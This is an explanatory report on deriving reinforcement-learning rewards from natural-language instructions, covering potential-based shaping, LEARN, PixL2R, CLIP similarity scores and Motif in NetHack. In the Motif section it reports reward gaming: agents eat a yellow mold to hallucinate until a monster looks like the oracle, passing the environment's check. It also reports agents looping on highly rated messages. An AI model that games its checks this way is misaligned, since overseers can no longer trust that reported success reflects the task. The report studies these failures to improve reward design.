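# Rewards built from natural-language instructions in reinforcement learning, and how they handle environment state and the order of steps

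## What does it mean to build a reward from an instruction?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Usually an engineer writes the rule that produces the number. This report covers research on deriving the rule from a natural-language instruction instead. For example, someone types "take the key, then open the door, and never touch the skull", and a procedure turns that sentence into a score for whatever the agent has just done.

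A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a sentence. The example instruction contains objects, an order and a prohibition, and a scoring rule can ignore any of them and still produce plausible scores for much of training. The instruction suits Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a character crosses rooms full of ladders, ropes, keys, doors and rolling skulls. Researchers have tested many of these methods on this game.

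### The decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) writes as ⟨S, A, p, r, γ, μ⟩. S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and μ gives the probabilities of the starting states. At step t, the agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ. The environment then moves to state sₜ₊₁ with probability p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), and the agent receives the reward rₜ = r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). In the room with the key, a state might list the positions of the character and the skull, whether the character holds the key, and whether the door is open. The actions are joystick moves.

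A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy for one episode produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in that episode. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 adds about 0.37 to the return if it arrives after 100 steps and about 0.13 if it arrives after 200.

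A standard Markov decision process (MDP) contains no language. *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) adds a command l, drawn from the set L of possible commands, and calls the result an MDP+L. This definition doesn't specify how l is used. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) separates two uses of language. In language-conditional learning, the text is part of the task, as when a player must follow the directions "go down the ladder and walk right immediately". In language-assisted learning, the text only helps with the task. For example, a manual might explain that a key opens a door of the same colour, or that one should jump over rolling skulls and walk under bouncing ones. *Select-to-Act* (2026) still uses this division.

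When the environment already rewards success, a reward built from an instruction acts as a hint, and a bad hint wastes time without changing what counts as success. When the environment gives no reward, the reward built from the instruction is the agent's only definition of the task.

### Why a reward at the end is not enough

The simplest reward is 1 when the whole task is done and 0 otherwise. Such a sparse reward is hard to learn from. Misra, Langford and Artzi (2017), in *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to move blocks around a simulated table. The agent had 81 possible actions at each step, and a task took 15.4 steps on average. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ sequences of fifteen such actions, and very few end with the right block in the right place. An agent that starts by acting at random will probably never reach the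 goal, so it gets no positive reward to learn from.

Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017), in *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, faced the problem of scarce rewards in Montezuma's Revenge, where the first reward comes only when the character reaches the key. A3C, then a leading algorithm, still scored 0 after 72 hours of play and more than 200 million frames. When they rewarded the agent for reaching a series of hand-picked spots, it consistently got out of the first room, with a mean score of 400. They had tried similar bonuses in Breakout, which rewards the player for every brick the ball breaks. The bonuses more than tripled the early score, but after 100,000 iterations the agent was doing worse than one without them. Extra rewards seem to help most when the game's own rewards are scarce.

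The usual name for such extra payments is shaping rewards. They carry a risk, since an agent may collect the bonuses and forget the task. One form avoids this, at least in theory. Choose a function Φ, the potential, that scores how promising each state is, and for every move from s to s′ add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Over three steps the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

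The intermediate terms cancel. As the trajectory grows longer, the first remaining term shrinks towards zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent's actions can't change this quantity, so the best policy stays the same. The proof applies to the result of learning that runs to completion, not to how quickly the agent learns. A poor Φ can still send the agent the wrong way for a long time.

Someone has to supply Φ, and language offers a way to do it. Goyal and colleagues argue that designing intermediate rewards is hard, particularly for people without training, whereas almost anyone can write "jump over the skull while going to the left". Seven years later, *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) still describes hand-crafted rewards as slow to design and difficult to align with what people want. In robotics, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*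 (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a success signal at the end cannot distinguish an action that advances the task from one that changes nothing or undoes earlier work.

A curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for reaching states it has not visited before, can also help when rewards are sparse. In *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2023), PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, failed in each of three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. With the bonus added, it succeeded in every run without any instructions. Beating plain PPO on a sparse-reward task is therefore weak evidence that a language reward is useful.

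### From commands to rewards

Early systems for instructing robots mostly translated a command directly into a sequence of actions. MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2014), in *Translating English to Reward Functions*, proposed defining the task by a reward function instead. In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) explained that an action sequence often fits only the situation it was written for. A reward function describes what to achieve and leaves the agent to work out how, so the same command still works in a new room or on a robot with different actions. Their system learned to map commands to reward functions from demonstrations of the commands being carried out. *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* describes the approach as machine translation from English into logical functions that also serve as rewards.

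Kaplan and colleagues brought the idea to deep reinforcement learning on Atari games in 2017. They first trained a network on 15,000 frames to place pairs of game frames and English commands in one vector space, so that the dot product of the two vectors was positive when the frames satisfied the command. The agent then worked through a list of commands, from "Climb down the ladder" and "Jump to the rope" to "Get the key". Each time the dot product was positive, the agent received a small reward and moved to the next command. The best agent scored 3,500 points, against 2,500 for the best entry then on the public leaderboard.

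The network determined only whether one command matched two frames. The order of the steps came from the list, which a person had written, and a counter enforced that order. Word order within a sentence also mattered. In the Breakout tests, an encoder that treated a sentence as an unordered bag of words did barely better than guessing. If "ball" and "paddle" trade places in a sentence about which of them is further right, the meaning is reversed but the bag of words stays the same. Encoders that kept word order had an error rate of about 4%.

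### Routes from a sentence to a number

One option is to train a classifier. Goyal and colleagues trained a network, LEARN, to estimate the probabilities that a description and a stretch of behaviour are RELATED or UNRELATED, and used the difference between the two probabilities as the potential Φ.

Similarity scores need no training on the task. A pretrained model such as CLIP turns an image and a sentence into two vectors, u and v, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|). *MARVL* (2026) gives the common formula, in which the total reward is the task reward plus the similarity score times a weight ρ. Kaplan and colleagues had avoided the cosine because one frame can satisfy several commands at once, and dividing by the vectors' lengths would lower its score for each.

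A language model can also write the reward as a program. In Eureka, the model drafts reward code, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the code based on results such as the success rate. Lee and colleagues report that agents trained this way reach the final goal but often follow the instruction poorly, because a success rate carries little information about how the agent got there. The code also needs variables such as the position of the key, so Zhang and colleagues consider such programs most practical in simulators and other instrumented settings.

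Another approach translates the instruction into a formal description of the task and computes the reward from that description. In Parac and colleagues' method, a language model writes a reward machine, a small automaton that records which steps are complete, and a vision-language model checks each image for the facts the automaton takes as input.

The newest systems train a reward model on large collections of robot video to estimate how far a task has advanced. *Yuheng* (2026) describes one such system, Robometer, trained on over a million trajectories. Its training combined comparisons between trajectories with a rule that counts frame t of a T-frame video as t/T complete.

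Few studies compare these approaches directly. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) summarises one by Klissarov and colleagues. It compared embedding similarity, reward code, direct questions to a language model, and reward models that learn from a language model's preferences between states. The preference-based reward models did best, although their rewards were noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour.

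### In the reward or in the policy

An instruction can also be an input to the policy, which then becomes π(a | s, l). Luketina and colleagues treat this separately from building rewards out of instructions. The two are easy to confuse because both produce agents that "follow instructions".

Misra and colleagues gave the sentence and the camera image to the policy network but used no language in the basic reward. They computed that reward from the true positions of the blocks: +1 for stopping in the correct final state, −1 for stopping anywhere else or attempting an impossible move, and a small penalty for every other step. Somebody had to supply the correct final state for each training example. Goyal and colleagues instead used language only to change the reward, so any standard learning algorithm could run unmodified. Kaplan and colleagues used the current command both to determine the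 bonus and as an input to the policy.

Whether the language component is part of the policy or the reward matters most when it makes a mistake. Suppose it confuses "key" with "coin". If it is part of the policy, the agent goes to the coin and gets no reward, so training discourages the error. But if it is part of the reward, the agent is rewarded for fetching coins and learns to do so more reliably. The rest of the discussion therefore concentrates on the reward.

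### What an instruction constrains

Huang and colleagues treat an instruction as three constraints on a trajectory. The action constraint covers the actions in the trajectories preferred under the instruction, the state constraint covers the states those trajectories pass through, and the temporal constraint covers the order of events. A trajectory matches the instruction only if it satisfies all three constraints. If it satisfies only some, they call it partially matched.

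A single clause can contain more than one of these constraints. "Cut down the tree", for example, specifies both an action and an object. Someone who cuts down a lamp post has followed part of the instruction, so it is hard to label that behaviour with a yes or no.

For "take the key, then open the door, and never touch the skull", some possible trajectories come out as follows.

| What happens | Action | State | Temporal |
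|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the key, opens the door and avoids the skull | yes | yes | yes |
| The agent makes the same grabbing and opening moves in an empty corner | yes | no | yes |
| The agent takes the key, and the door then opens by itself | no | yes | yes |
| The agent opens an unlocked door, then takes the key | yes | yes | no |
| The agent takes the key, brushes the skull, then opens the door | yes | yes | no |

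One word can change the order of steps in an instruction. Huang and colleagues compare "go down that ladder and walk right on the conveyor belt" with "go down that ladder after walking right on the conveyor belt". Both instructions describe the same two events, but the preferred order is reversed.

The action and state constraints in the table list what occurs in good trajectories, whereas the prohibition in the last row concerns something that must never occur. Huang and colleagues write "do not fall off the conveyor belt" in temporal logic as □¬p, which means that the statement p ("the agent falls off") is false at every moment. A reward that only adds points for completed steps cannot express this. In Montezuma's Revenge the omission may go unnoticed, because touching a skull kills the character and so the game itself enforces the ban. A household robot told to keep away from the stove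 has no such built-in enforcement.

### Rewards that need a memory

The reward in the MDP above is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove pointed out that many natural goals do not fit this form. For example, a robot should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it earlier, but the states and action at delivery are the same either way. They therefore let the reward depend on the whole history of states, R(⟨s₀, …, sₙ⟩), which makes it non-Markovian. The next state still depends only on the current state and action. However, standard methods for computing the best policy assume a Markovian reward.

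One way to handle a reward that depends on past events is to add the relevant history to the state. *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2012) gives perhaps the smallest example. To reward an agent only the first time it reaches a goal, the state needs at most one extra bit, which records whether the agent has reached it before.

An instruction to take the key and open the door without touching the skull needs two extra bits if the state shows only where things are now and whether the door is open. One bit records whether the agent has taken the key, and the other records whether it has touched the skull. Suppose the episode ends when the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if the first bit is on and the second is off. This reward is Markovian because it depends only on the enlarged state. The first bit would be unnecessary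 if the original state included the agent's possessions and the agent could not drop the key. Whether a reward is Markovian therefore depends partly on how someone chose to describe the environment.

Bacchus and colleagues think that choosing those extra variables by hand takes considerable cleverness, especially when the enlarged state has to stay small. Keeping the original state and looking for a better Markovian reward does not always work either, because no Markovian reward can express some tasks, as Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*.

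## What is lost when the reward ignores the scene?

A reward can depend on past events and still leave out most of what happened. An early example is LEARN, a network that Goyal and colleagues trained to estimate whether a description fits a stretch of behaviour. Its score depends on every action since the start of the episode, but only through the proportion of each joystick move. It does not use the positions of the character, the key or the skull.

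### How LEARN turns a sentence into a reward

The training material came from 20 recordings of people playing Montezuma's Revenge. Goyal and colleagues cut them into 2,708 three-second clips and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to write 6,870 descriptions. Cao, Ramachandra and Yu (2023) reused the data in *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and quoted a few descriptions with their original spelling, such as "climb up of the laddar and go the left".

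LEARN makes no use of the images in these clips. It takes the record of actions and reduces it to an action-frequency vector f, which has one component for each possible action:

f[k] = (number of steps on which the player took action k) / (number of steps).

Goyal and colleagues trained the network on 160,000 pairs, each made of a vector and a description. For a positive pair, they took the vector from a randomly chosen stretch of a clip and used that clip's own description. For a negative pair, they either swapped in the description of a different clip or kept the description and replaced the vector with a random one. The network learned to output two probabilities, p_R for RELATED and p_U for UNRELATED, which add up to 1.

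When an agent then trains on a new task, the network scores it after every step. Let fₜ be the vector for all the actions the agent has taken up to step t. The potential is

φ(fₜ) = p_R(fₜ) − p_U(fₜ),

a number between −1 and 1, and the language reward for the step is γφ(fₜ) − φ(fₜ₋₁). For "Jump over the skull while going to the left", φ is high when jumps and left moves make up a large share of the actions. The agent gains when its latest move brings the proportions closer to those the network associates with the sentence.

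### Why it worked in Montezuma's Revenge

Goyal and colleagues tested LEARN on 15 tasks, each with a fixed starting point and a fixed goal. The game's own reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Over 500,000 steps of training, agents with the language reward completed an average of 1,529 successful episodes, compared with 903 for agents without it. The agents with the language reward learned faster on 11 of the tasks and slower on one.

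The count of tasks is better evidence than the average, because a single task accounts for most of the difference between the averages. Cao and colleagues plot the curves for single tasks, and on the fourth one LEARN's agents reached almost 12,000 successes, against about 6,000 for agents without language. Averaged over all 15 tasks, that difference accounts for about 400 of the 626 episodes that separate the two averages. On the harder sixth task, the agents with LEARN reached only about 90 successes.

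Button presses were enough even though the descriptions are full of ladders, skulls and ropes. Goyal and colleagues explain that most objects in the game allow only one kind of interaction, so naming the object nearly determines the action. For example, a clip of someone climbing a ladder contains many up or down moves, so the network can learn to link the word "ladder" to those moves without any image of a ladder. The same shortcut would fail quickly in a kitchen, where a drawer can open or close and a robot can lift, tilt or push a cup.

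### Two trajectories with one vector

Suppose the instruction is "go down the ladder, walk right and jump over the skull". Agent A presses DOWN four times, RIGHT four times and then JUMP twice. Agent B makes the same ten moves in the opposite order. It jumps twice beside the ladder, walks right along the platform and then presses DOWN four times where there is nothing to climb. The table gives the shares of DOWN, RIGHT and JUMP as the episode goes on.

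| Steps so far | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00, 0, 0 | 0, 0.50, 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 |

After ten steps the vectors are identical, so φ must be identical too. There are 10!/(4!·4!·2!) = 3,150 different sequences that produce this vector, and the same ten moves in another room produce it too. A sequence of 40 DOWNs, 40 RIGHTs and 20 JUMPs also produces it, because the components are fractions rather than counts.

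Using fractions also reduces how much each action can change the vector as the episode goes on. One more action at step t can change a component by at most 1/t, which is only 0.0025 at step 400. The agent therefore gets its clearest language signal at the beginning and very little near the end of a long task, whatever the instruction says about the last step.

### What the language rewards add up to

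Agents A and B receive different rewards along the way, since their vectors differ at steps 4 and 8. Over the whole episode the differences cancel. As in the three-step sum for Φ, the intermediate terms drop out, and the discounted language rewards over T steps add up to

γᵀφ(f_T) − φ(f₀).

The total language reward depends only on the first and last vectors. If φ(f₁₀) is 0.6, φ(f₀) is 0 and γ is 0.99, both agents collect 0.99¹⁰ × 0.6, or about 0.54, even though Agent B did none of the instructed steps in the specified order.

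The cancellation does protect against one familiar exploit. With a plain bonus for every jump, an agent could keep collecting reward by jumping on the spot for ever. With LEARN's reward, jumping on the spot gives a positive reward only while the share of jumps moves in a favourable direction. Once φ settles at, say, 0.8, each further step gives a small negative reward of 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.008.

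*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common overstatement about loops. Individual steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, and the only protection is that looping cannot raise the discounted total.

### When the best policy stays the same

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this form of reward leaves the best policy unchanged. They also proved that no other additive reward based on transitions guarantees this when the designer knows nothing about the environment's transitions and rewards.

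Applying the guarantee to episodes that end takes more care, because the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains. This term depends on the final state, which the agent's actions influence.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a small counterexample. From a state with potential Φ = 0, an agent can move to either of two goals, and both end the episode. The first goal gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The shaped reward is 1000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the agent chooses the first goal whenever γ is above 10/99. At γ = 0.99, the shaped rewards are 990 and 109.9.

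Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero at whatever state ends the episode, including when a time limit ends it. The same state can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it in the middle of another episode. An earlier proposal, to give no shaping reward on the final move, does not work because the misleading difference in potential can occur one step before the end.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) treats the time limit more loosely. It sets the potential to zero at true terminal states, but when an episode is cut off at 324 steps, it only bounds the potential term that remains. At γ = 0.99, that term would be at most 4% of the largest potential.

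LEARN needs a further argument before any of this applies, because φ depends on past actions, while Ng and colleagues' potential depends on the state. In their supplement, Goyal and colleagues add the action counts to the state, which makes the potential an ordinary function of the enlarged state. The game's transitions and rewards don't depend on the counts, so the best way to play stays the same. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) later extended the argument to potentials that depend on the whole history of visited states.

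LEARN's supplement does not mention the potential at the end of an episode. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits LEARN with preserving optimality, but also explains that the final potential term depends on the agent's actions and can break this guarantee. LEARN's proof is therefore incomplete for episodes that end, unless the implementation sets the final potential to zero.

An agent that never reaches the goal can earn more than one that does. If the language reward and the game reward have equal weight and γ is close to 1, an agent that reaches the goal with a final φ of −0.2 ends up with about 0.8, while an agent that never gets there but finishes with a φ of 0.9 ends up with about 0.9. The reported results give no sign that this happened on a large scale, since the agents with LEARN reached their goals more often. However, the experiment measured success and did not test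 the guarantee.

Setting the last potential to zero closes the gap, but it also makes the total language reward −φ(f₀) for every episode, whether or not the agent followed the instruction. The instruction can still influence how the agent explores during learning, but not how finished trajectories rank. If the last potential keeps its value, the instruction does affect that ranking, though only through the proportions of different moves. Neither version rewards the agent for doing the steps in the right order.

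*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* shows how a potential can mislead an agent that is still learning, using a navigation task in which lava kills the agent. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, scaled so that the starting state has a potential of −1. Dying moves the agent from a negative potential to zero, so stepping into the lava earns a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, that step earns 0.5, while the best step forward earns at most 0.12. The total shaping reward over an episode is the same whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so only the task reward distinguishes the two outcomes, and an agent that has not yet found the goal has no task reward to learn from.

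LEARN's potential can also be negative. If the potential is zero at the end of an episode, an agent whose actions matched the instruction poorly (φ = −0.5) would gain 0.5 on the step on which it died.

Later work keeps potential-based shaping but gets the potential from a different source. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* sets the potential Φ to zero at terminal states and keeps improving Φ during training, which an earlier result on changing potentials allows. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes methods that convert almost any bonus into one that preserves optimality. Roughly, they let the agent collect bonuses during the episode and subtract their total on the last step.

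### From button presses to pixels

Goyal and colleagues acknowledge three limits of their method, LEARN. Its vector does not record the order of actions. Its reward has no access to the state, so it can only connect instructions such as "Go towards the key" or "Avoid the pit" (both examples from Cao and colleagues) with the moves that typically accompany them. The method also takes only one instruction per task and cannot move through a series of them.

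A year later, the same team addressed the second limit in *PixL2R* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2020) by replacing the action counts with video. They worked in Meta-World, a simulated robot arm with household objects such as a tap, a window and a coffee machine. LEARN could not have worked there because the arm moves continuously, so there are no separate actions to count.

PixL2R takes as input the frames recorded so far by three cameras. An image network turns each frame into a vector, and a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one element at a time, condenses these vectors into one. A second recurrent network does the same for the words of the description. Further layers combine the two results and output a score between −1 and 1. This score is the potential φ, and the reward again has the form γφ(now) − φ(before).

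Goyal and colleagues chose negative pairs more carefully than in LEARN. Whenever a scene held several objects, they paired the video with a description meant for one of the other objects. Both objects were then in view, so the network had to identify which one the arm was handling. If a video of the arm pressing a button were instead paired with a random description such as "open the window", there would often be no window in the scene, and the network could score well just by checking whether the named object was present.

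They also changed the training target, because an agent's trajectory is always unfinished while it is being scored in training, and the first few frames don't show which object the arm is heading for. For the first l frames of a video of L frames, the target was therefore l/L if the description matched and −l/L if it did not. The penalty for a wrong guess grows as more of the video is shown, and the result is an early progress score.

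The data covered 13 tasks, with 100 arrangements of objects each, and 520 descriptions. For the tests, Goyal and colleagues began with 39 new arrangements and kept the 16 on which a hand-written dense reward, which gives credit for progress at every step, clearly outperformed a sparse one. Adding PixL2R's language reward to the sparse reward improved learning significantly. Adding it to the dense reward raised the mean number of successful episodes from 79.4 to 126.9. Selecting arrangements where the dense reward did well probably put the language reward at a disadvantage in this second comparison.

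The team then removed parts of the design one at a time, always on top of the dense reward.

| Reward | Mean successful episodes |
|---|---|
| Dense reward alone | 79.4 |
| With PixL2R | 126.9 |
| PixL2R, last frame only | 133.5 |
| PixL2R, words without their order | 138.3 |
| PixL2R, frames averaged without their order | 78.4 |
| PixL2R, one camera | 100.4 |
| PixL2R, trained to classify RELATED or UNRELATED | 102.0 |

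Averaging the frames eliminated the entire gain, more likely because it blends the arm's current position with all its earlier ones than because it discards their order. Goyal and colleagues attribute the result to the lost order, reasoning that nobody can infer the direction of the arm's movement from an unordered set of frames. But a single frame doesn't show the direction either, and the version with only the last frame did as well as the full model. In these tasks, the last frame shows nearly everything that matters, such as whether the window is open.

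Ignoring word order did no harm in Goyal and colleagues' experiments, whereas in Kaplan and colleagues' Breakout tests the encoder's accuracy fell almost to chance without it. Goyal and colleagues used short descriptions, such as "push the green button", and the words alone were enough to identify the task. When they measured how strongly each word affected the score, "green" and "button" had the largest effect in that sentence. Verbs had a strong effect mainly for the tap and the window, which allow two opposite actions.

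So PixL2R's reward could take objects into account, but its experiment could not show whether the model would handle the order of steps, because none of the instructions depended on order. Goyal and colleagues warn that the ablation results depend on the domain, and that the last frame would work less well where it does not show the whole situation. They also note that the model still takes a single instruction, though a list could be worked through one instruction at a time. In later tests, rewards of this type sometimes slowed learning.

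### Two buttons on one table

In the PixL2R scenes, every object was the only one of its kind, so the network might have learned little more than how to recognise a button. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Natural Language Reward Shaping Models to Spatial Relations*, Yun (2020) put two objects of the target's kind in each of 30 new scenes from six tasks. Workers had to write descriptions that picked out one of the two, such as "push the button near the door".

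Yun compared three versions of the model. One learned from the original data, one from the original data and the new relational data, and one from the original data without any description containing "left" or "right". Each version supplied rewards for 90 training runs. All three did about as well as the hand-written dense reward and far better than the sparse reward alone. The version without "left" and "right" did best, and the version with the relational data did worst.

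Yun suspects that the test of relational language was too easy. The original model did best of the three, which would suggest that it could already handle spatial relations, but this is hard to believe because it had seen the fewest relational words. Before the videos could be made, an agent had to learn each scene from the dense reward, and Yun discarded scenes in which it failed. That reward ignores obstacles, so crowded scenes with a hidden target tended to drop out. Many workers had also written only "push the left button", and Yun had to filter out descriptions that fitted both objects.

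The task reward could also have hidden a failure in the language reward. A model that cannot tell the two buttons apart still rewards the arm for moving towards buttons. The arm then presses the right one fairly often by chance, and the policy learns the rest from the sparse task reward. Testing whether a language reward distinguishes two objects would require comparing its scores for both directly, or training without the task reward.

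### Video frames in Montezuma's Revenge

In 2023, Cao and colleagues reused LEARN's game and data for a network that predicts whether a clip matches a description. The network passes 15 evenly spaced frames from each 150-frame clip through a pretrained image encoder, and encodes the description with BERT, a pretrained language model. Each set of vectors then goes through a transformer, which relates all the elements of a sequence to one another. The network averages each output into a single vector and makes its prediction from the two vectors.

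After 500,000 steps, the agents averaged about 1,760 successful episodes, compared with roughly 1,500 for LEARN. They reached LEARN's final level about 15% sooner. Successes rose from about 90 to 120 on the sixth task. On the fourth, they rose from almost 12,000 to 14,000, which again accounts for half of the difference in the averages.

Yet the new network was worse at the task it was trained for, classifying 67% of pairs correctly compared with about 82% for LEARN. Cao and colleagues attributed this to differences in the supervised training, but the negative pairs probably matter too. LEARN's negatives included random vectors and descriptions from anywhere in the data, which are often easy to reject. Cao and colleagues took each negative description from another part of the same recording, where the same character moves among similar objects. The two percentages therefore measure different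 skills, and neither predicts how useful the reward will be.

It is also unclear how much the order of the frames contributed. A transformer followed by an average gives the same output for shuffled frames unless the model marks each frame with its position, and no such marks appear in the description of the model. The experiment changed the images, the language encoder and the negative pairs at once. It supports the view that observations help, but provides little evidence about whether their order matters.

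### A reward that took only the game's messages

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) combines a much narrower view of the state with a far more capable judge. It uses NetHack, a dungeon exploration game whose levels differ every time. On 10 to 20% of screens, the game prints a line of text, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!". That line is the only part of the screen that Motif's reward uses.

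To build it, Klissarov and colleagues showed Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, pairs of messages from recorded play and asked which one suggested better progress. The model could also choose neither. From 500,000 pairs they trained a small network r that gives preferred messages higher scores. The agent receives

r(m) / N(m)³

for message m, where N(m) counts how often m has come up in the episode. Messages with scores below the median pay nothing.

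The count makes this reward depend on how often a message has already appeared. A second "The door opens." earns an eighth as much as the first, and a third earns a twenty-seventh. Without the count, agents fell into endless loops. They kept going back to armour and weapons, which they could not use in that version of the game, because the language model rated messages about those items highly.

Llama 2 also made plain mistakes when it read a message without the scene. It preferred "There is a staircase up here" to a message about solid stone on the grounds that the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon, although a staircase up leads to shallower levels.

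Even so, an agent trained on this reward alone achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. It also behaved more like a human player. Agents trained on the score killed their own pet in 99.4% of games, because doing so earns points, while agents trained on Motif's reward did so in 33.4%.

The best-known result came from a task in which the agent must find the oracle, a character who lives several levels down. No earlier method had made real progress on it without human demonstrations. With Motif's reward added to the task reward, agents succeeded about 30% of the time, but they hardly ever left the first level. They had learned to survive until a yellow mold appeared, kill it and eat its corpse, which made them hallucinate and see monsters as other creatures. They then stood next to a monster without attacking until it looked like the oracle, which met the environment's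 test for completing the task.

The agent exploited the environment's check rather than the language model's score. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found this exploit, but Motif's reward taught the survival skills needed to find it. Klissarov and colleagues call the effect misalignment by composition, in which two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour produce unwanted behaviour when added together. Motif's reward is not potential-based, so the invariance theorem does not cover it. A potential-based version would not have removed the exploit either, because the theorem preserves whatever is best under the environment's own reward, and the environment rewarded a hallucinated oracle just as it did a real one.

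The outcome also depended on the wording of the prompt. With a prompt that meant nearly the same thing, the agents went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. Klissarov and colleagues then changed the check so that success counted only when the agent was not hallucinating. Motif still solved the task, though less often. Adding one fact about the state ruled out the false success, but someone had to watch the agents play to learn which fact was missing.

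Motif's successors still use a language model's judgments but turn them into rewards differently. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) has the language model rate messages from the agent's own play during training, so it needs no dataset collected in advance. It matched Motif on a range of sparse-reward NetHack tasks. *MaestroMotif* builds a separate reward for each skill from a description of that skill, and uses code written by a language model to decide when to use each one.

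## What happens when partly matching behaviour is rewarded?

Motif's reward depended on one line of text on the screen. A more common design compares the camera image with the instruction and rewards the agent according to how similar they are. Unlike LEARN's action counts, an image can show the key, the door and the skull. But the agent also gets some reward for behaviour that matches only part of the instruction. In several experiments, agents with these partial rewards did worse than agents with no instruction.

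### How resemblance becomes a reward

CLIP has two networks, one that turns images into vectors and one that does the same for text. They are trained on pairs of images and captions so that the vectors for an image and its caption point in similar directions. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, explains that an agent's reward can then be the cosine similarity between the vectors for the current image and the goal text.

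This score has no threshold that marks the task as done. Suppose the embedding of an image of an open door is at an angle of 20° to the embedding of the sentence "open the door", and that of an image of a latched door is at 30°. The scores are 0.94 and 0.87, so the agent gets 92% as much reward when the door is latched as when it is open.

Huang and colleagues argued in 2023 that near misses earn some reward because gradient-based training produces a smooth function, so an input close to a correct example gets a score close to the correct one. The same applies to classifiers such as LEARN, which output a probability. Smoothness helps the agent learn because the reward rises as its behaviour gets closer to what was asked. However, a slightly low score can mean either that the agent did something slightly different or that the model is unsure about a correct attempt. Huang and colleagues consider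 it infeasible to find one cut-off that separates the two cases for every instruction.

The partial rewards also add up. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a common setup in which a pointer marks the current sentence in a list of instructions. The agent collects the similarity score at every step, and the pointer moves to the next sentence once the total for the current one reaches 2.0. At 0.25 per step, an agent whose behaviour only partly matches the sentence reaches that total in eight steps. It then earns rewards for the next sentence without having carried out the previous one. These rewards are added directly to the game's own, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not cover them.

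### State entanglement and composition insensitivity

Huang and colleagues describe two faults in similarity scores. In one, state entanglement, the score reflects the wording but not the state that the behaviour leads to. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" differ by one word, so their vectors may be close even though the outcomes are very different.

Composition insensitivity means that the score hardly depends on whether the agent has done every part of an instruction, or in what order. For "pick up a tool, then fix a machine", an agent may earn a high score just for picking up the tool. For "turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance", it may earn a high score for doing the maintenance first. The pointer keeps the sentences of a list in order but doesn't control the order of steps within a sentence, and a sentence often contains several steps. One instruction for Montezuma's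 Revenge, for example, is "Go up the ladder at the left end, jump to grab the key".

To test for these faults, Huang and colleagues took matching pairs of a trajectory τ and an instruction l, and changed one member of each pair so that the two should no longer match.

| Alteration | Trajectory | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | τ played backwards | l |
| Negation | τ | "do not do l" |
| Swap | τ₂, then τ₁ | l₁, then l₂ |
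| Truncation | τ₁ only | l₁, then l₂ |

The models gave high scores to the altered pairs in all three test environments, even though their training had included similar altered pairs as negative examples. The evidence is weaker for some alterations than for others. In a variant of the truncation test, the trajectory contained both parts but the instruction contained only the first. A high score there is reasonable, because the agent followed the instruction before doing something else. One model, a version of PixL2R, used only the latest frame, so it could not detect a swap unless that frame showed what the agent had done earlier.

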